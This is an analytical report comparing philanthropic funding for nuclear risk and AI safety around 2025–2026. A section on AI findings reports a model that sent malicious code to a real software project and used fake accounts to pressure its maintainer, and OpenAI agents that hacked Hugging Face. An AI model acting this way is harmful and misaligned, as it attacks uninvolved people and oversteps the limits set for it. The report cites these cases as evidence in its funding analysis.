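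In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, his condition for returning was that the United States end its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data about its forces, and the United States responded by doing the same.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Putin had offered to keep to these limits for another year, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

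The end of the treaty did not immediately start an arms race. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But both countries have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that loading as many as possible could nearly double their deployed arsenals, though it considers that very unlikely and expects smaller increases over several years. Each government also knows less about the other's forces than it did under the treaty, which encourages both to plan for the worst.

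China's nuclear build-up may be slower than donors have heard. Longview Philanthropy puts it at roughly 100 warheads a year, on course for more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. At 20 a year, China would have only about 700 warheads at the start of 2030, compared with just over 1,000 at 100 a year. The growth is easier to see in launchers, since China now has more for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

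Kristensen and Korda wrote their estimates for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose summary of the year, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), describes other bad signs. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both sides took steps to avoid escalation. A year later, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document.

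Spending on nuclear weapons also reached a record in 2025. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons counted nearly $119 billion, almost $17 billion more than the year before, according to *Global nuclear weapons spending hit record high in 2025*. Spending is a poor measure of danger because a country can spend more without becoming more likely to use its weapons. Some of the money covers overruns on projects such as the new American land-based missile, which will cost about 81% more than planned.

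Nobody can say exactly how much the nuclear danger grew, because the main forecasting studies used different questions and death thresholds. But the loss of the last treaty, a war involving a nuclear power and a clash between two other nuclear powers all suggest that it did grow, which gave donors who respond to danger good reason to give more.

### The main attempt at revival

Longview was already looking for nuclear grants before the invasion. The largest effort since then is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that review proposals together and share the cost of the best ones. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, now called the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, organised it with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens (which runs its own nuclear research network) and an anonymous donor. Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025)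 reports that the members pledged up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie. Carnegie said that support for nuclear research and training had "dwindled" despite rising dangers, and called on other foundations to join.

The consortium planned to distribute the money over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of it probably did not add to total nuclear funding, since Carnegie and Longview already funded nuclear work and might have supported similar projects anyway. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's programme, told Axios that people might look back on this as the moment the field gained "a new wave of philanthropic interest". Nine months later, the consortium had announced one new partner, the Global Challenges Foundation in Sweden.

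Carnegie awarded $3.2 million in October 2025 and $8.2 million in January 2026, together about three times its annual average since 1983. But that average includes decades when a dollar bought much more, and Carnegie was already one of the field's two largest funders before the invasion. Any increase it made was too small to raise the field's total noticeably.

### Whether the field lacks ideas or money

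The consortium's first round of grants is the best available evidence on what is holding nuclear work back. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025) invited applications in June for two-year grants of $50,000 to $750,000. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the members chose 12 of nearly 500 applications, for grants totaling $5.44 million.

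Only about one application in 40 succeeded, but this doesn't prove much because an open call with a simple form can attract many weak applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* gives a more useful figure, valuing the "promising proposals" at more than $68 million. The consortium therefore funded about 8% of the work it considered promising, measured by cost. If every applicant kept to the $750,000 limit, there were at least 91 promising proposals, and the consortium turned down at least 79 of them.

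The $68 million is one and a half times what the whole field receives from philanthropists in a year, but less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026 alone.

These figures suggest that the field is short of money rather than ideas, though they may overstate the number of good new ideas. The consortium's members want other donors to join them, so they have a reason to describe many proposals as promising. Some promising proposals may also prove poor on close review. Some applicants were probably established groups trying to replace MacArthur's grants, in which case the total includes existing work at risk of ending. But even if only a third of the proposals were worth funding, they would have cost about $23 million, more than four times what the consortium awarded.

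AI funders turn down good proposals too. Coefficient Giving expects to keep doing so because it wants to prioritize its most important bets. But it says its impact is limited mainly by its staff's time, and it thinks the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. In the nuclear field, by contrast, qualified people seem to be asking for money that nobody is offering.

However, one consortium member had a large unspent balance in a fund that can support work on nuclear weapons, AI, engineered diseases and other threats. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* shows that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund received $8.25 million in 2025, granted $1.68 million and had $7.46 million left in early December. That balance was larger than the consortium's entire first round, to which the fund contributed about $40,000.

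Much of the fund's money arrived late in the year, so it may not have been available when the consortium chose projects. But the balance shows that a fund can have cash and a declared interest in nuclear risk, yet spend little on reducing that risk. Nuclear groups need donors who will choose their work over work on other threats, and a larger general fund doesn't guarantee that.

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) opened two months after New START expired and closed on 29 May. It raised the maximum grant to $1 million and allowed the largest projects three years, but did not increase the overall pledge. The consortium planned to announce its decisions in late autumn or winter.

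### How much nuclear money goes to AI

Some nuclear funders have tried to attract donors who worry about new technology. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, named these donors as one of the groups she hoped would join the consortium. Longview now gives particular attention to how AI might affect nuclear weapons, including their control and the risk of escalation.

The table shows how far this shift has gone in recent grants. It combines the awards in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) and *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) with the other funders' share of the consortium's first round. The categories are based on the grants' titles and descriptions.

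| Main subject | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and nuclear weapons specifically | 0.9 | 6% |
| Several new technologies, or AI as a research tool | 2.8 | 20% |
| Nuclear risks in space | 2.1 | 15% |
| Everything else | 8.1 | 58% |
| Total | 13.9 | 100% |

One of the two grants specifically about AI went to the Arms Control Association and its partners for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. The other went to the Institute for Security and Technology for a programme that teaches nuclear and AI specialists about each other's fields. AI's share of the money is between 6% and 27%, depending on how much of the second category one counts. Most of the money still supports older subjects such as crisis communication, deterrence and training.

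Smaller funders lean further towards AI. In 2025, seven of the ten grants from Founders Pledge's fund mainly concerned AI and three mainly concerned nuclear weapons, although the nuclear grants were larger on average. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund lists three grants for October 2026, worth $250,000 in total. One supports talks about AI and nuclear weapons, and the other two deal with conflicts or accidents in space that could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

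There is a good case for studying these risks early, before militaries come to depend on the technology. Kristensen and Korda conclude that AI already contributes to many of the systems governments use to command nuclear forces. They assume it mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not with targeting or the decision to launch. The grants are thus partly a precaution against possible later uses.

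This work could also bring some AI donors into the nuclear field. The danger for nuclear groups is that donors will fund work related to AI and neglect problems that existed before it. For example, a hotline between two governments can fail during a crisis even if neither uses AI.

### What happened on the AI side

AI safety funding grew as AI systems became more capable, which fits the idea that donors give more when a danger grows. The timing of particular findings helps show what donors were responding to.

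The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published two of the most worrying findings of 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the first, from a July test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against cyberattacks, reported no resulting harm. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

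The second finding was about capability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favoured the attacker, since nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the change was fast. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's much easier test network until April.

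Neither report could have caused the growth in funding, because Coefficient Giving doubled its AI commitments in 2025 and committed $352 million in August 2026, two months before the first report appeared. Its staff might have heard about the July test privately or noticed the April result, but the increase was well under way by then.

A third case is more closely linked to a grant. Over several days, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research helped investigate the hack independently, and Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Coefficient Giving mentions the investigation as an example of Redwood's work, but not as the reason for the grant. Redwood had already researched how to control AI systems that might be working against their users.

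In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons for its expansion. One was that AI capable of transforming society might arrive within a few years. The evidence listed was fast progress in what models could do, the rise of AI agents that write software, unprecedented revenue growth at AI companies, and personal experience of using AI every day. The list included no accidents or cases of misbehaviour. Coefficient Giving therefore seems to have responded to a danger it expected, and the findings later in the year suggest that its expectations were reasonable.

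The other reason was to prepare for a possible wave of new donations. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks money they receive now is worth more than money in two years. It has also changed its process so it can spend faster. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, is about 29 times the nuclear consortium's whole first round.

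Rising danger probably does not explain the full increase in AI funding. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026, which could reflect a fear that AI will make biological attacks easier. But the funder is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animal welfare, where danger has not risen in a similar way. Part of the growth in AI funding must therefore come from funders having more money to give, or expecting others to have it.

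### Why danger moved one field and not the other

Rising danger may help explain when AI money arrived, but it did not bring in nuclear money on a comparable scale. A lack of warning does not explain the difference, because funders knew five years in advance when New START would end. The United States and Russia used the treaty's only extension in February 2021, the same month that MacArthur announced it was leaving nuclear work.

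Short AI timelines are one reasonable explanation for the difference. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, research to make it safer must be ready by then, and later funding may be useless. Nuclear war has no such deadline, so a grant in 2030 can still lower the risk in 2031. A donor who cares about both dangers might therefore fund AI work first and return to nuclear work afterwards.

This argument justifies some delay, but donors could easily take it too far. A nuclear war could happen in any year, and a donor who waits until 2030 does nothing to reduce the risk before then. Coefficient Giving says AI groups need time to hire and plan, and nuclear groups do too. If experienced specialists leave the field because nobody will pay them, later donors can't quickly replace them.

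Another possible reply is that donors respond to danger only where they think their money can reduce it. If the nuclear danger doubled while tractability halved, a dollar spent on reducing nuclear risk would have the same value as before under the simple formula for comparing causes, and flat giving would make sense.

The reply has some force because events that raise the danger can also make it harder to reduce. Russia's suspension of New START increased uncertainty about its forces and ended much of the cooperation that arms control needs. Russia now refuses to discuss nuclear limits separately from its wider dispute with the United States. China broke off talks in response to American arms sales to Taiwan, and says its arsenal is too small to join negotiations on reductions. The Federation of American Scientists also points to funding cuts at the American agencies that would negotiate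 and carry out a new agreement.

But the loss of official channels can make private work, such as unofficial talks between experts, more useful. Researchers can also look for ways around the obstacles. One proposal is for countries to check each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, under agreed rules, now that inspectors are unlikely to gain access. Nobody knows whether governments would accept such a system, but researchers can develop it before relations improve.

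The $68 million in promising proposals also makes it hard to believe that the problem has become completely intractable. The consortium asked applicants to identify a particular risk and explain how their work would reduce it. Its members, who know the field well, found far more good answers than they could fund. They may be too optimistic, but general donors who never looked at the proposals are less able to judge.

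Donors could also use this reply to excuse any pattern of giving, by calling a problem tractable when funding rises with danger and intractable when it doesn't. The explanation can be tested only when the prospects for progress change, which may have just happened. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. But Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

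Donors have already funded some work that could build on such an opening. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $250,000 to start an unofficial dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. If the official talks make progress and nuclear philanthropy still stays near $45 million a year, it will be much harder to argue that donors held back only because they saw no chance to be useful.

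## Technology fortunes and the 2026 rise in AI safety giving

Most of the money for AI safety came from technology fortunes, and rising danger alone does not explain the growth in funding. Perhaps AI safety receives more than nuclear risk simply because people who worry about AI made fortunes in software and people who worry about nuclear war did not.

If so, technology donors in general should favour AI safety, few AI safety donors should come from outside technology, and AI safety giving should have risen after the donors' fortunes did.

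### Where the fortunes came from

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, left a few years later but kept his shares, and then co-founded Asana, which makes software for managing work. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website about nonprofits, cites Forbes estimates that put his wealth at $2.7 billion in 2011 and $10.6 billion in February 2026. He and Cari Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

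Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the couple moved this stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was another early Anthropic investor, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, invested in Anthropic in 2021 under an earlier name. Moskovitz and Tallinn were funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, so their AI investments cannot explain why they first became interested in AI safety.

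The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, by contrast, comes from an AI company. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson (2026) values the stake at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, but that figure looks out of date. OpenAI said in March that it was worth $852 billion (Ruwitch, 2026), which would make the stake worth about $222 billion.

Anthropic's founders and staff are the newest group of potential donors. The seven founders together own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

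### How shares become grants

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The listing gave founders and staff a public market for their shares, but a charity still has to wait through several steps before it can spend any of the money:

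1. **Pledge.** About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares.
2. **Matching.** The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges.
3. **Lock-up.** Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, so many employees must wait until spring 2027. The founders must wait up to a year for most of their shares.
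4. **Donor-advised fund.** Many donors put shares into an account at a charity that manages donations for them. They usually get tax relief at once and recommend grants later, and the account has no minimum yearly payout.
5. **Grant.** The charity that runs the account sends money to the organisation the donor recommends.

If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, charities would receive 4,000 with the match, worth $332,000 at the offer price. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45% above that price by 4 December, which would make the same gift worth about $481,000.

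The founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. But Anthropic's filing for the listing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when. Sataua explains that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling votes are cast.

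Technology donors have a mixed record of keeping such promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". For example, the Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that this funding seems not to have materialised.

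Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If that baseline is the offer price, as Canelakes reports, the board could make its first addition at about $124.50 a share. The company has given no timetable for grants.

### From pledged billions to AI safety grants

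The table values Anthropic's shares at the offer price and OpenAI's at the March valuation.

| Source of money | Value ($ billion) | When grants could begin | Amount set aside for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 222 | Already under way | Part of more than $130 million for AI resilience |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 112 | Some in spring 2027, most by late 2027 | None announced |
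| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | No timetable | None announced |
| Anthropic staff pledges and company match | 66 | Mostly from spring 2027 | None announced |

These sources add up to about $470 billion, roughly 250 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Most of it will probably go to other causes. Anthropic says it will keep doing AI safety research in-house and use the Public Benefit Fund for other kinds of giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI, as Olson reports. Outside AI safety, the company has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco.

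The OpenAI Foundation also supports other causes, including curing diseases and strengthening civil society. By late September it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes but had paid out less than $200 million, according to figures Manifund cites. It had therefore paid less to all causes combined than the $250 million Manifund expects it to give to AI safety alone in 2026, so that estimate makes more sense if it refers to commitments rather than payments.

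Forecasts of AI philanthropy vary widely because they measure different stages of this process. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that donors would give about $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of those assets annually. The $40 billion covers all causes and depends on OpenAI listing as well as Anthropic.

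*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much of this wealth would reach AI safety. Its model starts with the founders' shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake, then accounts for when the owners can sell, how quickly they give and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, $6.84 billion a year becomes available for AI safety from 2028. Because organisations need time to find and train people, the field can use only $0.92 billion of that effectively in the first year and cannot use the full amount until 2033.

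If nuclear funding stayed at $45 million, AI safety funding of $6.84 billion would be about 150 times as large, while $0.92 billion would be about 20 times as large, half the ratio expected for 2026. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with donors' plans, since they expect to commit twice as much in 2026 as the field could use in 2028 under the model. Definitions explain part of the difference, because the model counts only $0.22 billion of AI safety funding for 2025, compared with Manifund's $0.57 billion. Either the field can absorb money faster than modeled, or donors are already giving it more than it can use well.

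### Why the listing did not cause the 2026 rise

Manifund published its 2026 estimate before Anthropic went public, and most of Anthropic's founders and staff cannot sell their shares until 2027. The 2026 increase therefore came mainly from older fortunes and the OpenAI Foundation, though some of the money may have come from donors' private sales of AI shares.

Growth in Moskovitz's fortune, the largest of the older ones, does not explain the increase well either. His estimated wealth took about 15 years to quadruple, while Coefficient Giving's yearly AI commitments are on course to grow at least sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Most of that rise must come from a decision to spend faster or to spend a larger share on AI.

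Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster on global health mainly because Moskovitz and Tuna have long wanted to (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Reid adds that money does more good now than it will once new donors arrive, and that charities need time to prepare for larger budgets. Coefficient Giving made a similar point about preparation when it expanded its AI grants.

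Expected AI wealth can thus raise giving before anyone sells a share. Technology wealth explains the timing of the rise only in this indirect way, with donors who have older fortunes acting early because they expect newer ones to follow. The couple's Anthropic stake may also have affected their plans as its value rose, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the nonprofit that holds it is undisclosed.

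### Technology donors who chose other causes

Technology wealth alone does not produce AI safety funding. The Gates Foundation, built on the Microsoft fortune, concentrates on global health and poverty. Berger compared $40 billion to four or five years of the foundation's spending, which implies $8 billion to $10 billion a year, at least four times the expected total for AI safety in 2026. Elon Musk was an early donor to AI safety, but Fortune reported in November that most of what his $16 billion foundation gave in 2025 went to another of his own nonprofits.

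Even the largest AI safety donors spend heavily on other causes. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation and Coefficient Giving have committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028. That is $1.5 billion a year, about 33 times what philanthropists now give annually to work on nuclear risk.

Not everyone who works in AI gives to AI safety either. In July 2026, a technology podcast led AI workers to donate $40 million to help chickens, pigs and other farm animals (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). This one campaign raised almost as much as philanthropists worldwide give in a year to reduce nuclear risk.

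Some technology money goes toward promoting AI or opposing strict laws on it. Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety, but more of its AI work aims to speed up progress or find beneficial uses. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start the political group Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The group campaigns against strict state laws on AI. Although this is political spending rather than philanthropy, it shows that donors who made fortunes from AI do not all view its dangers the same way.

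Technology fortunes have also paid for nuclear work, so technology wealth does not in itself keep donors away from nuclear risk. The Hewlett Foundation funded its nuclear grants with a fortune from the computer company Hewlett-Packard. Jeff Skoll, eBay's first president, founded the Skoll Global Threats Fund in 2009, which covered nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change until it closed in 2017.

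### AI safety donors from outside technology

Large AI safety donors who did not make their money in technology are hard to find. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give $40 million in 2026. But the fund pools other people's money and does not publish a full account of its sources. The German investor Jan Beckers, who has committed €50 million over three to seven years, works in finance but invests in technology.

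The Astralis Foundation plans to give about $100 million and raises money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. It does not accept donations from major AI companies or their staff, but it could accept one from someone who became rich through, for example, an online shopping business.

Older foundations contribute little. MacArthur's fortune came from insurance, but very little of its AI grantmaking counts as AI safety funding.

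If every donor to Astralis and Zhang's fund came from outside technology, those two funds alone would give AI safety about three times what nuclear work receives. That is very unlikely, and the true amount from donors outside technology could be close to zero. People without technology fortunes also worry about AI, but the field depends on donors with such fortunes at its present size.

### Taking out the money from AI companies

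Fortunes made from AI itself, a subset of technology wealth, contribute less to the 2026 total than the publicity around Anthropic's listing suggests. The table starts with Manifund's 2026 figures and removes funders step by step, holding nuclear funding at $45 million.

| Money removed, adding to the rows above | AI safety funding left ($ million) | AI dollars per nuclear dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,852 | 41 |
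| OpenAI Foundation | 1,602 | 36 |
| Macroscopic and Tallinn | 1,458 | 32 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 1,258 | 28 |
| Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz's other grants | 224 | 5 |

The row for Macroscopic and Tallinn probably removes too much, because both had money before their Anthropic shares became valuable. The Longview row rests on an even harsher assumption. Longview advises many donors and does not say how each became rich, so the table counts all their money as coming from AI companies. Even then, donors would give AI safety 28 times as much as nuclear work.

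Most of the drop comes in the last row, which is mainly Facebook money. AI fortunes supply between 14% and 32% of expected 2026 funding, depending on what counts as an AI fortune, so the present gap depends far more on one couple's Facebook fortune than on AI wealth. The balance could change quickly once Anthropic's founders and staff can sell their shares.

### Whether AI money can pay for scrutiny of AI

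As that money arrives, the people who investigate AI companies may come to depend on those companies' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the November before it helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

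One problem is that budgets would rise and fall with share prices. Anthropic's stock fell from about $95 to $87.64 in its first three days of trading. This cut the estimated value of the company's fund and its staff's matched pledges by $12 billion, more than six times the funding expected for AI safety in 2026. A serious accident could lower share prices further, just when investigators needed more money.

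Donors who own AI shares also have a conflict of interest, because they lose money if a grantee's findings damage the company. Grantees know this, and some might soften a report without being asked. In 2026 at least two-thirds of AI safety funding came from other sources, if Coefficient Giving is counted as independent, so the objection applies mostly to the next few years.

Coefficient Giving will give up the shares it gets when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, normally by donating them to a charity that supplies bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this keeps both Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation from having a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars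 by the end of 2027.

This rule is sensible, but it does not cover shares owned by outside donors, and Coefficient Giving is looking for more such donors. Smith calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives", though Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit has a similar limit. They will not profit personally, but the nonprofit will have more to give if Anthropic does well.

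Astralis has a stricter policy, refusing money from AI companies, their staff, and governments and political parties that are active in AI policy. It also says that no single donor dominates its budget. This protects it better than the other rules, but rules out what may soon be the field's largest source of money. Astralis expects to provide only about 5% of AI safety funding in 2026, so the field could not adopt its policy without scaling back its plans.

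Donors who own AI shares may still support restrictions on the industry. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, yet his grant priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Berger also argues that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, since government institutes have struggled to keep their staff and companies should not regulate themselves. Both points are fair, but a grantee would still be safer with several funders whose fortunes do not rise and fall together.

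### Size and direction

Much of AI safety's funding lead over nuclear risk comes from the wealth of its donors. They could not have increased funding so quickly without very large fortunes, and no nuclear funder has access to anything similar. If AI safety had depended on foundations like MacArthur and Carnegie, the same enthusiasm would have produced a much smaller lead.

Wealth explains less about why the money went to AI safety, because many of the donors had settled on how to choose causes long before they were rich. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about his own donations for GiveWell's blog in 2010. His co-founder Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they had discussed which charities could do the most good.

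The AI boom favoured donors who were already interested in AI risk. People who took advanced AI seriously were more likely to start or invest in AI companies early, and the progress that worried them then made them rich. Nuclear risk has no similar mechanism, because the collapse of a treaty does not enrich the people who hoped to save it. This helps explain why rising danger brought so much more money to AI safety than to nuclear risk reduction.

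These donors could still have supported both causes. If Coefficient Giving moved $50 million, or 5% of its expected 2026 AI funding, to nuclear work, nuclear funding would more than double and the ratio of AI to nuclear funding would fall from 41 to 19. One per cent of the shares set aside through Anthropic's staff programme would cover almost 15 years of nuclear philanthropy at the current rate.

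## Whether AI draws money because it is new

Technology fortunes explain how AI safety giving could grow so quickly, but their owners could have given some of that money to nuclear work. A common explanation for why they did not is that AI is new and nuclear war is not. This covers three separate claims:

1. People fear unfamiliar hazards more than familiar ones, so AI seems more frightening than a danger the world has lived with since 1945.
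2. Foundations would rather start work in a fresh field than continue work in an old one.
3. New fields offer cheap opportunities that nobody has tried, so early grants achieve more.

The first two would be biases, because they would draw money to AI even if that money would do more good elsewhere. The third is a form of neglectedness, and a careful donor should take it into account, but it applies less as a field gets more funding.

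### How people judge unfamiliar hazards

Psychologists have studied the first claim since the 1970s. They ask people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new each one is and how many people it could kill at once, then look for qualities that tend to go together. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the best-known summary of this work, places hazards on a map with two scales. The first, "dread", combines catastrophic potential, deadly consequences and a lack of control. The second measures how unknown a hazard seems, and is high for dangers that are new, invisible, slow to cause harm or hard for scientists to understand.

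Nuclear weapons are at the extreme end of the dread scale. Nuclear war falls on the more familiar side of the second scale, since most people know roughly what a nuclear explosion does. Radioactive fallout seems less familiar because nobody can see it and its effects can take years to appear. Slovic found that dread was a better predictor than unfamiliarity of how risky people considered a hazard and how much they wanted governments to reduce it. So his research gives no reason to expect people to fear AI more than nuclear war just because AI is newer.

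Slovic drew this map long before modern AI. Two recent studies, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), apply the same general approach to AI. Both focus on how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits, so they don't show where AI would fall on the map relative to nuclear weapons. AI would probably count as unfamiliar, because it is new and its worst effects lie in the future. Its dread score is harder to guess. According to the first study, earlier research has consistently found that people see useful technologies as safer. Many people find AI tools useful every day, so AI should seem less dangerous to them than nuclear weapons, which they never use.

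It is also unclear whether people fear AI less once they know it better. In Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, which questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026, 46% of those who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to the Japanese website Karapaia's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). But in an April 2023 YouGov poll, about 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

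Age may explain part of the YouGov result, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned and probably use AI more. The two questions also cover different harms. Someone who uses AI every day might worry less about its effect on elections but find it easier to believe that it could become very powerful. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving seems to have reacted this way, citing daily use of AI as one reason for expecting transformative AI sooner.

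Donors and their advisers may also judge risks differently from the public. Slovic found that specialists' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year more closely than dread or unfamiliarity. But AI and nuclear war, unlike car accidents or smoking, have no yearly death toll on which to base a judgement, and grantmakers who have to guess could still be influenced by their feelings.

### Surveys that ask about both risks

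Every poll that asked the same people about both dangers found more concern about nuclear weapons. In the most carefully designed of these, from April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. One question was how likely AI was to end the human race, and those who thought this impossible skipped the next question, about how concerned they were. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and just under half about AI.

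A larger YouGov poll of 20,810 adults earlier that month mentioned "profound risks" from AI before asking the question, which could have frightened people. It also found 46% concerned about AI, so this wording probably made little difference. Naming a specific cause did seem to raise concern. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, only 43% were concerned, fewer than were concerned about nuclear weapons alone. The figures for AI and nuclear weapons may therefore both be too high, but their ranking is easier to trust.

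In two other surveys, YouGov asked people in Britain (*There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence*, 2023) and the United States (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction.

| Survey | What people answered | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that it will end humanity | 66% | 46% |
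| United States, April 2023 | At least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 70% | 44% |
| Britain, 2023 | Among the three most likely causes of extinction | 55% | 17% |
| United States, August 2025 | Among the three most likely causes of extinction | 55% | 16% |

The gaps range from 20 to 39 percentage points, far more than the three or four points of sampling error in the American polls. They are also wide among the kinds of people who might become technology donors. In the August 2025 survey, 58% of people with family incomes above $100,000 chose nuclear war and 21% chose AI. Among adults under 30, the figures were 61% and 21%. Very few of these people are philanthropists, but nothing suggests that being young or well off is enough to make someone rank AI above nuclear war.

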